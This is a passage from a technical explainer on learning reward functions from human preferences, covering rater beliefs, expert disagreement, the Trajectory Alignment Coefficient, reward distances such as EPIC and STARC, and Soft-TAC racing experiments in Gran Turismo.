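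Errors in the estimates can do a lot of harm, though, because comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the estimates for the tile robot are all 1.5 too high, so that a move toward the charger earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. Each time the robot steps forward and back it earns 1, so it can collect more by pacing forever than by reaching the charger. If the estimates are too low in a task that is supposed to continue, the agent gains by ending it.

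One remedy is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest estimated advantage, since adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which action is highest. Knox and colleagues compared this with using the estimates as rewards in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better approach from whether the agent could gain by going around in a loop. In the other two, both approaches were near-optimal.

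A second remedy is to let segments continue past the end of a run and fix the reward at zero for every step after that. Adding a constant to the rewards of the other steps then changes the predictions, so the labels can correct the constant. In the experiments, this made the estimates more accurate but often left some bias toward ending or prolonging runs.

### What the rater thinks the agent can do

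The regret model assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends, but a rater may not expect this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper's model keeps the formula for regret but replaces the best policy with the one the rater believes the agent will follow after training.

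They define the ideal belief as one that produces the labels from which training gets the best policy it can, given the pairs available. Their main theorem bounds the cost of departing from it. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ. The trained policy's return then satisfies

return ≥ return with ideal beliefs − δ / (1 − γ)

An error of 1 can cause a loss of at most 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and at most 100 when it is 0.99. These are worst cases, in which the agent is in the misjudged state nearly all the time. The theorem assumes comparisons of single steps, noiseless labels, and a policy that stores a separate action for each state and matches every label.

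To test the idea with a less restricted policy, Dandekar and colleagues used a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a goal and two cliffs. The agent takes a random action some fraction of the time, however well it has learned. A simulated rater labels the runs while assuming some fraction, which may be wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Random actions the rater assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
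|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the rater had correct beliefs about them. Compared with correct beliefs, mistaking the perfect agent for a clumsy one lowered its return by between 4.4 and 6.2, while assuming perfection lowered the return of the two clumsiest agents by only 0.4 and 1.1. Assuming a perfect agent was therefore a fairly safe default in this grid, although a steeper cliff could change that.

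Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs influence real people's choices. Participants compared pairs of legal simulated drives, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched no video. After filtering, each group had 46 people.

Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, everyone judged the same clips, so an agent trained on the crash group's labels could learn to drive more cautiously than one trained on the labels of the group that saw good driving.

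Designers can keep raters' beliefs accurate by showing them typical behaviour from the current agent before each round of labelling. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a designer could also use this to manipulate raters, for example by hiding the agent's failures.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

Since raters respond to what they see beforehand, a designer could try to make them judge according to the preference model the software uses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery task. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip. Calculating these values requires knowing the true reward, so this experiment only tests whether raters can be influenced at all. In other experiments, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, or changed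 only the question they asked.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table compares each group with a control group:

| Change | Target model | Labels closer to the target? | Near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | Yes | More often |
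| Numbers on screen | Regret | Yes | More often |
| Training, same task | Partial return | Yes | Less often |
| Training, same task | Regret | Yes | More often |
| Training, new task | Partial return | Yes | More often |
| Training, new task | Regret | No | More often |
| Question only | Partial return | Slightly | More often |
| Question only | Regret | Not significantly | More often |

The groups in the first experiment had about 40 people each, but those in the other experiments had only nine or ten. The researchers judged the policies by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test.

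Labels that fit the assumed model better don't always produce a better policy. People taught to calculate partial return gave labels that matched the partial-return model much more closely, but the policies learned from those labels were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial return doesn't capture. Teaching people to calculate it may even have removed more information, because accurate raters make fewer errors, and those errors show how large the differences in return are.

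Training people to calculate regret in one task and then testing them in another didn't bring their labels closer to the regret model. These participants reported more trouble concentrating, so the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck. The question instead moved their answers significantly toward regret, which ignores luck.

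### Human labels beside scripted ones

Scripted teachers usually judge by partial return, as the standard method assumes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled clips from several simulated tasks themselves and compared their labels with a scripted teacher's. In every task, the two sets of labels often differed. In one pair, the scripted teacher chose the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to the goal, but the human chose the other clip because the robot in the first had flipped over.

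Such disagreements can arise even when raters label carefully. Raters had instructions for this task to mark a robot down if it had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal, but the scripted teacher had no such rule.

Kim and colleagues' own model drops two parts of the standard assumption. The reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far in the segment, and some steps count more than others:

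score of a segment = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both the rewards r and the weights w. In the maze task, the weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn toward the goal or a fall. The table shows the average scores of agents trained on each kind of label, measured by the task's own reward or success rate:

| | Standard model, scripted labels | Standard model, human labels | Preference Transformer, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, human labels |
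|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

With the standard model, human labels led to worse agents than scripted ones in all three groups of tasks. With the more flexible model, the average gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that the human labels were informative and that the standard model couldn't make full use of them. Results still varied widely between tasks. In one large maze, the flexible model scored 42 with human labels and 23 with scripted ones, while in another it scored 20 with human labels and 45 with scripted ones.

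Kim and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. The standard model failed because its reward depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot count rotations.

A person's choices may not match a reward they wrote themselves. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward favoured speed around the circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands. The person who designed this reward then compared 1,000 pairs of clips by eye. Leaving out ties, the designer's choices matched the reward in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about half expected from guessing.

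The disagreement rate of 39% is close to that of the students who labelled backflips, but here a misunderstanding of the task can't explain it. Merk and colleagues think that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which is hard to express as a reward for each step. People also can't see everything the reward measures, such as how fast the drone is rotating about each axis. Some of the disagreement may be inconsistency, which the researchers could have estimated by showing the designer the same pairs twice.

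More than a third of the designer's labels disagreed with the hand-written reward, so researchers using that reward to check the labels would have counted those as errors. An agent trained on the labels still learned to fly the loops, in simulation and on a real drone. The same method also produced a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

### Experts who disagree

With several experts, a single reward model has to fit all their labels. Suppose the tile robot can take a short wet route, a long dry one, or a middle route that is slightly wet. One expert cares only about speed and ranks them short, middle, long. Another cares only about staying dry and ranks them in reverse. If each expert labels every pair once, the labels for each pair are split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three routes the same return. It would do the same if neither expert had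 a preference. The robot's choice then depends on chance or on small errors in the reward.

If the first expert provides 60% of the labels, the short route gets the highest reward, the middle route gets about 0.27 less, and the long route another 0.27 less. A robot that maximises this reward takes the short route every time, not 60% of the time. It never takes the middle route, even if both experts would have found it nearly as good as their favourite. A small change in who does the labelling can therefore switch the robot from the short route to the long one.

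Some recent methods estimate how far to trust each expert. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference between two trajectories' returns in the Bradley–Terry formula by a trust value α for the expert who compared them. An α of 1 gives the standard model, an α of 0 removes the influence of the expert's labels, and a negative α in effect reverses them. The software learns the trust values and the reward together.

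The labels can't determine which experts are right, because reversing the reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so the majority determines the initial direction. In tests with three reliable simulated experts and one who always favoured the worse trajectory, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs. When it started from a large random reward, it did so in only 36% of runs. When three of the four experts always favoured the worse trajectory, it was wrong every time.

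They also trained agents on four simulated robot tasks in which most experts were reliable. The method produced good policies where PEBBLE, which gives all experts equal weight, failed. When some experts' preferences were reversed, it also outperformed methods that check each label separately for errors, such as RIME.

However, these simulated experts all follow, ignore or reverse the same true reward, whereas real experts may want different things. Suppose three experts want the robot to be fast, a fourth wants it to stay dry, and every comparison sets one aim against the other. The fourth expert's labels then look exactly like a saboteur's. The method would give this expert negative trust and count each vote for a dry route as a vote for a fast one, which is worse for the expert than being ignored.

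Other methods keep more of the disagreement. Hosseini and colleagues describe PrefMoE, also from 2026, as learning several reward models and mixing them in proportions that depend on the trajectory. Different criteria can then matter in different situations, but the proportions don't depend on which expert provided a label. Crowd-PrefRL, from 2024, has every user label the same pairs and can identify groups with minority views. A designer could then train a separate agent for each group, but if there is only one robot, someone still has to decide which group's preferences it should follow.

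## Measuring how far a reward ranks trajectories as the expert does

A designer who has decided whose preferences an agent should follow still has to check whether a given reward reflects them. One way is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does, but this can be slow. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that a production-level agent for the racing game takes about ten days to train, using one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

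Judging a reward by the agent trained on it can also hide the reward's errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. If the agent behaves badly, either the reward or the learning algorithm may be at fault.

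### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing rankings before any training takes place. An expert compares pairs of trajectories, and software calculates the return of each trajectory under the candidate reward. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) is then

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

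- P is the number of agreeing pairs, which the expert and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number of disagreeing pairs, which they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number of pairs that tie under the reward but not for the expert.
- Y is the number of pairs that tie for the expert but not under the reward.

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank correlation, and it leaves out any pair that ties for both the expert and the reward. The result is 1 if the two orderings match on every pair and −1 if they are opposite on every pair. In the paper's smallest example, the expert prefers the first and second trajectories to the third, and the reward agrees only about the first. P and Q are both 1, so the TAC is 0. The formula doesn't require a complete ranking, so it works here even though the expert never compared the first trajectory with the second. Without ties,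 the TAC is twice the proportion of agreeing pairs minus 1, so 90% agreement gives 0.8.

Suppose an expert ranks four runs of the tile robot, from best to worst:

1. the five-move detour around the water;
2. a roundabout dry route of nine moves;
3. the three-move route through the water;
4. five dry moves that never reach the charger.

With −1 per move and +10 for the charger, the dry runs return 5, 1 and −5, and the wet run returns 7 − *w*. The six possible pairs then give these results:

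| Penalty *w* | Agree | Disagree | Tied by the reward | TAC | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | Through the water |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | Either of the two shortest |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Detour |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Detour |

Raising the penalty from 3 to 7 improves the TAC without changing the robot's route. But if something blocked the detour, the robot would go through the water with a penalty of 3, whereas with a penalty of 7 it would take the nine-move route, as the expert prefers.

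The calculation needs no true reward because it compares the reward with the expert's choices. The expert can also compare gambles, which the software ranks by average return. For example, the self-driving car's reward with a crash at −50 scores 1 at first. If the expert also ranks a drive with a 10% crash risk, placing it between parking and a certain crash, the score falls to 0.67.

However, the coefficient assumes that the expert ranks trajectories by return. If the expert ranks them by regret instead, even the true reward can have a TAC below 1, because it may give equal returns to clips that the expert ranks differently.

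### Rescaling and shaping

Some changes to a reward make no difference to the best policy, and a good measure should ignore them. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking and the TAC stay the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the TAC unchanged if all runs continue forever, but can change it if they differ in length.

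Designers often add *potential-based shaping* to speed up learning. They choose a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the tile robot, Φ could be −2 times the distance to the charger. Without discounting, each move toward the charger then earns a bonus of 2, and each move away earns a penalty of 2. Over a whole run, these add up to Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first. Every route to the charger from three tiles away therefore adds 6 to the robot's reward, so the robot can't increase its total bonus by going back and forth.

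Shaping adds different amounts to runs with different starting points. On a dry floor, a direct run from three tiles away returns 7, and one from nine tiles away returns 1. Shaping adds 6 to the first and 18 to the second, for totals of 13 and 19. If the expert prefers the shorter run, the reward ranks the pair as the expert does before shaping but not after, although the best policy is the same.

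Muslimani and colleagues prove that the TAC stays the same under every shaping function if and only if the two sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Their theorem covers endless discounted runs, where the last state's contribution vanishes. In a finite recording, the last state matters too. The standard method usually compares clips that start in different states, so a TAC calculated from its labels could change when the designer adds harmless shaping.

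### Distances from a true reward

When researchers know the true reward, they can measure how far another reward is from it. EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used to compare reward models, comes from Gleave and colleagues. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version that removes any shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

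The average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standard versions of the two rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and defines the distance as √[(1 − ρ)/2]. The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones.

A small EPIC distance between two rewards guarantees that an agent optimal for one loses little return under the other. The guarantee also holds in environments with different dynamics, where the agent's actions have different effects. It weakens if the agent often takes steps that are rare in the sample.

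Later distances account for the environment's dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD, which avoids judging a learned reward on steps far from those in its training data. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) present a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC does not provide this guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and the return actually lost was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

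These distances are useful for testing learning algorithms on benchmarks, but a designer who is still looking for the right reward has no correct reward to compare against. Knox and MacGlashan's 2024 test, like the TAC, uses human preferences, but it shows only whether a reward is misaligned. Penalties of 1 and 3 for the wet tile would both fail such a test, and the designer wouldn't learn that 3 is closer to what the expert wants.

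### Choosing a reward in Hungry-Thirsty

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people choose rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, a task on a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

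Eleven practitioners chose between two rewards at a time. Each made four choices under each of three conditions. They always had access to the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

| Information about the two rewards | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
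|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.006), as were both reductions in workload. The paper summarises them as a 41% rise in success, relative to the original 65%, and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload. Participants also took about half as long with the TAC, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the times exclude what an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

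The choices were relatively easy because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. The study therefore mostly shows that the TAC can distinguish a reward that works from one that fails almost completely. Even agents trained on the better rewards fell far short of the best possible average of about 96 steps, and their results varied greatly with the training settings.

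The researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps without hunger rather than asking a human expert to rank them. The ranking therefore had none of the errors or differences in judgement that a person might introduce. The researchers used the same measure to judge the trained agents.

### Tuning eight weights in Lunar Lander

In their 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores. The practitioners watched 15 of these pairs. Six saw the TAC after every change of weights and five didn't, though both groups saw the returns their current weights gave the clips.

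The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded 125 landing attempts. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the TAC touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, respectively. Participants with the TAC also reported about 30% lower workload than those without it.

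The difference of 43 points has a standard error of about 27, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The control group's average also depends on one person, whose reward led to landings in 99% of attempts, while the other four rewards led to none.

The individual results are more informative about the TAC itself:

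| TAC of the final reward | Participant saw the TAC | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The three rewards with the lowest TACs failed completely, and the two with the highest succeeded almost every time. For the rewards in between, the TAC is a poor predictor of the result. Kendall's tau-b between the two columns is 0.51, a moderate correlation in a very small sample.

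The rewards with TACs of 0.62 and 0.68 both give 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and 1 for leg contact, with the same weight on distance. But the one that failed also subtracts 0.1 for every step in which an engine fires, and penalises tilting ten times as heavily. If a landing needed the main engine for 200 steps, the fuel penalty would be 20, as large as the difference in reward between a safe landing and a crash.

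The fuel penalty may also have helped this reward get the higher TAC. When both clips in a pair showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash, because the quick crash saved fuel. A fuel penalty helps a reward rank such pairs correctly, even if the penalty outweighs the reward for landing properly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would explain why this reward had a higher TAC and yet led to a worse policy.

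The reward with a TAC of 0.73 probably failed for a different reason. It gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent that has never landed safely gets no guidance. The TAC measures whether a reward orders trajectories correctly, but an agent may be unable to learn even from a reward that does.

### One wrong pair out of 190

A reward with a high TAC can also lead to a bad policy, because TAC counts every pair of trajectories equally. Suppose an expert ranks 20 runs of the tile robot. The robot docks with its charger in the best run and stops on the tile beside it in the second best. In the other 18 it ends up further away, and the expert ranks these by distance. A learned reward orders every pair correctly except the top two runs, because it gives a slightly higher return for stopping beside the charger than for docking.

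The reward agrees with the expert on 189 of 190 pairs, which gives a TAC of 0.99. But an agent that maximises the reward will stop beside the charger every time and eventually run out of power.

A second reward puts docking first and ranks the other 19 runs in reverse. It gets 19 pairs right and 171 wrong, for a TAC of −0.80. If actions have deterministic outcomes and training finds the best policy under this reward, the robot docks every time.

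But training may not find that policy. Under the second reward, the return falls as the robot gets closer to the charger, until it happens to dock. The first reward guides the robot almost the whole way. The order of mediocre runs therefore matters for learning, which Muslimani and colleagues give as a reason to measure the whole ranking and not just check the best policy. But you can't tell from a single number whether the errors are at the top of the ranking, where they determine what the agent finally does, or at the bottom, where they mainly affect how it learns to do it.

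This happened in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Assuming no ties, their test accuracies correspond to a TAC of about 0.93 for the Reacher reward and 0.86 for the Itch Scratching reward, yet the agents trained on these rewards nearly always failed.

One remedy is to give some errors more weight than others. *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulations for testing robots, uses Mean Maximum Rank Violation to check whether a simulation ranks policies as the real world does. The measure takes the largest gap in real performance between each policy and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these gaps across policies. Swapping a good policy with a terrible one therefore counts for much more than swapping two nearly equal ones. To apply this measure to an expert's ranking, a designer would also need to know how large the gaps are.

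Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a reward error usually does little harm in language model training if the wrongly scored answer still receives less than the model's initial average reward, or if the model almost never produces that answer. An error can even help if the model already favours a mediocre answer, because scoring that answer too low can stop training from getting stuck on it. Versions of ranking accuracy that account for these effects usually predicted the trained model's performance better than the ordinary version, but the correlation could still be weak.

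### Which trajectories to compare

The TAC also depends on which trajectories the expert ranks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that makes this easy to calculate. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
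| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If the expert compares outputs drawn at random from the model, nearly all the informative pairs contain the first and second outputs, which the reward orders correctly, so the TAC is 0.85. If the expert ranks each output once, the reward orders one pair correctly and two incorrectly, and the TAC is −0.33. The policy that maximises this reward always produces the third output, which is the worst.

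Whether training gets that far depends on how long it lasts and how well the agent explores. Shang and colleagues' result about rare answers holds only for a limited training time, and the longer training runs, the rarer an answer must be for it to hold.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit the same weakness. In their maze, an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared the two rewards using EPIC and the correlation between their returns, which is the measure closest to the TAC. On an expert's runs, the rewards barely differed by either measure, because the expert never goes near the spot. Yet an agent trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

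The measures did detect the problem on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, where the EPIC distance rose from 0.00005 to 0.397. The expert behaviour got the agent around the wall, and the random behaviour took it away from the usual path. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of plausible behaviour, but not impossible steps such as teleporting.

Muslimani and colleagues similarly advise ranking different kinds of runs. In Hungry-Thirsty, they took four runs each from partly trained agents with low, medium and high returns. They also calculated TACs for 54 rewards using samples of different sizes, and compared them with the TACs from 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100, so a dozen may be enough for a rough comparison in this small task. But they drew the small and large samples in the same way, so behaviour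 missing from one would probably be missing from the other.

A recent use of the TAC has this limitation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) learns rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway driving, and evaluates each one by its TAC against a known true reward. It uses 500 trajectories that share a starting state, recorded at different stages while an agent trained on the true reward. These trajectories range from poor to good, but none comes from an agent that has learned to exploit a flawed reward. A similar set of Reacher trajectories would probably not include the arm spinning at high speed.

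*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* instead calculates the TAC on trajectories that agents produced while training on the learned rewards. These can include behaviour that a flawed reward encourages. On a running task, the TACs of five methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.88. But if each method is scored on its own agent's trajectories, differences in TAC may partly reflect differences in the trajectories.

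Ma and colleagues tested directly whether the TAC predicts which agent an evaluator will prefer. Their system has a language model write ten rewards for a racing agent, then trains agents on the five with the highest TACs. A vision-language model compares the trained agents, and its preferences help filter the next set of rewards. This model's choices matched those of human experts 74% of the time, while the experts matched each other 79%.

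The researchers pooled 400 of these preferences, calculated TACs from random subsets, and checked how often the reward with the higher TAC had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were well above chance only with about 100 preferences or more. Even this result may be optimistic, because the 400 test preferences included the ones used to calculate the TACs. The system had collected only 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

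## Training fast, aggressive and timid drivers from preferences

Designers can use the TAC to fit a reward as well as to check a finished one. In the second half of their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues turned the TAC into a loss function called Soft-TAC and used it to train racing agents in Gran Turismo 7 on preferences for fast, aggressive or timid driving. The learned rewards had only one or two adjustable weights, so readers can see how each set of preferences changed the reward and how the reward changed the driving.

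### A smooth version of the score

The TAC changes only when two trajectories swap places in the ranking. A small change to a reward's weights usually swaps nothing, so the score gives the software no hint about which way to adjust them. Soft-TAC replaces the count of agreeing and disagreeing pairs with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average over labelled pairs of y × tanh(α × (return of first − return of second))

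loss = 1 − Soft-TAC

Here y is 1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory, −1 if the expert prefers the second and 0 for a tie. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and α controls its steepness. Suppose the preferred trajectory is ahead by 2 in one pair, ahead by 0.5 in another and behind by 3 in a third. With α at 1, the three terms are 0.96, 0.46 and −1.00, and Soft-TAC is 0.14. With α at 10, the terms are almost 1, 1 and −1, and Soft-TAC is 0.33, the same as the TAC.

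Soft-TAC and cross-entropy differ most on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two returns in the direction of the label, with α at 1:

| Lead of the preferred trajectory | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

Cross-entropy corrects larger errors more strongly, whereas Soft-TAC corrects most strongly when two trajectories have similar scores. It barely corrects large errors because the tanh curve is flat at both ends.

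Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the difference with five items whose features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reward equal to a single weight times the feature. Four labels correctly prefer the higher of two neighbouring items, and one label wrongly prefers item 2 to item 4. With cross-entropy, the weight stops rising at about 0.5, where the four correct labels each push it up by 0.37 and the wrong one cancels them by pushing it down by 1.48. With Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon has almost no effect, and the weight reaches 2.3 after 40 passes through the data. It would keep rising slowly with more training, because the loss sets no limit on it.

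This helps when the label is wrong. But Soft-TAC also gives little weight to a correct label if the reward contradicts it strongly enough, because the loss treats an expert's mistake and an error in the reward the same way.

### Two theorems about the limit

Muslimani and colleagues prove two results about Soft-TAC as α goes to infinity. The first assumes that the labels are transitive and free of errors, and that at least one available reward ranks every labelled pair correctly. Under these assumptions, a reward minimises the loss if and only if it ranks every labelled pair as the expert does. Only the order matters, so in the self-driving car example the loss is the same whether a crash is scored −50 or −100.

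The second theorem allows wrong labels. The chance of an error can vary from pair to pair, as long as it is always below one half. The reward that minimises the expected loss is then the same as it would be with perfect labels. The reason is that the losses for the two possible labels of a pair always add up to 2. If a pair's loss under the correct label is L and the label is wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss is

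0.7 L + 0.3 (2 − L) = 0.6 + 0.4 L

which is smallest when L is smallest. Pairs with more errors count for less, but a reward that fits every pair perfectly still minimises the total. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study the wider family of losses with this property. They also prove that if a reward ranks all of a language model's possible answers correctly, training on it improves on the original model. The result does not guarantee the best policy, and it covers a single choice rather than a long sequence of choices.

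The racing experiments do not meet the theorems' conditions. Muslimani and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, because an infinite α would bring back the original problem of a score that gives no guidance. None of the learned racing rewards ranked every pair correctly either.

### How they collected the preferences

Muslimani and colleagues started from the reward for GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players and is now, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* (2026), a permanent feature of the game. This reward is a weighted sum of features. For each preference, they let the software learn only the weights they considered relevant, restricted those weights to between 0 and 15, and left the rest at their defaults.

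To train the fast driver, they recorded 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a 13.6 km track. A program marked the run with the shorter lap time as preferred in 1,429 of the 1,540 possible pairs. The runs used 19 different cars, so the two runs in most pairs must have differed in car as well as driving.

For the aggressive and timid styles, the researchers recorded 79 races by agents trained on slightly altered versions of the GT Sophy reward. Experts watched the videos without any statistics and ranked the races from most aggressive to most timid, in small groups that each used the same car. The rankings gave 118 pairs, and the timid preferences appear to be the same pairs in reverse. The researchers describe aggressive driving as frequent attempts to overtake, which may lead to more collisions and more time off the track, and timid driving as keeping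 away from other cars.

For each loss and each set of preferences, they fitted six rewards from different random seeds and trained agents on those rewards. The preferences covered only 19 cars, but the agents learned to drive all 552 in the game.

### A preference for speed

The only weight to learn here was the one on progress, the distance the car advances along the track at each step. This weight is 1 by default.

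| | Progress weight | Mean lap time | Incomplete laps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |

Given the same preference for speed, Soft-TAC raised the weight sevenfold, while cross-entropy halved it. The cross-entropy agents drove more slowly than agents trained on the default reward, which had not been fitted to these preferences. Soft-TAC's advantage over both groups was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.003 for lap time).

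The two rewards rank the labelled runs almost identically, with a TAC of 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy. A TAC of 0.965 corresponds to about 25 wrong pairs out of 1,429, if there are no ties. Muslimani and colleagues explain the low weight by the same mechanism as in the five-item example. The few pairs that the reward ranked wrongly pushed the weight down strongly enough to cancel the much weaker pushes from the pairs it ranked correctly.

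Because the other weights were fixed, raising the progress weight to 7 had the same effect on the best policy as dividing every other term by 7. The agent could then sacrifice what those terms encouraged to go faster.

The labels show that faster driving is better, but not how much it is worth compared with everything else in the reward. The six Soft-TAC weights ranged from 3.9 to 8.2, yet all had a TAC of 0.97. The final weight therefore depended partly on fitting details such as the learning rate and stopping rule. Training agents with a range of fixed progress weights and comparing their lap times could show whether 7 is a particularly good value.

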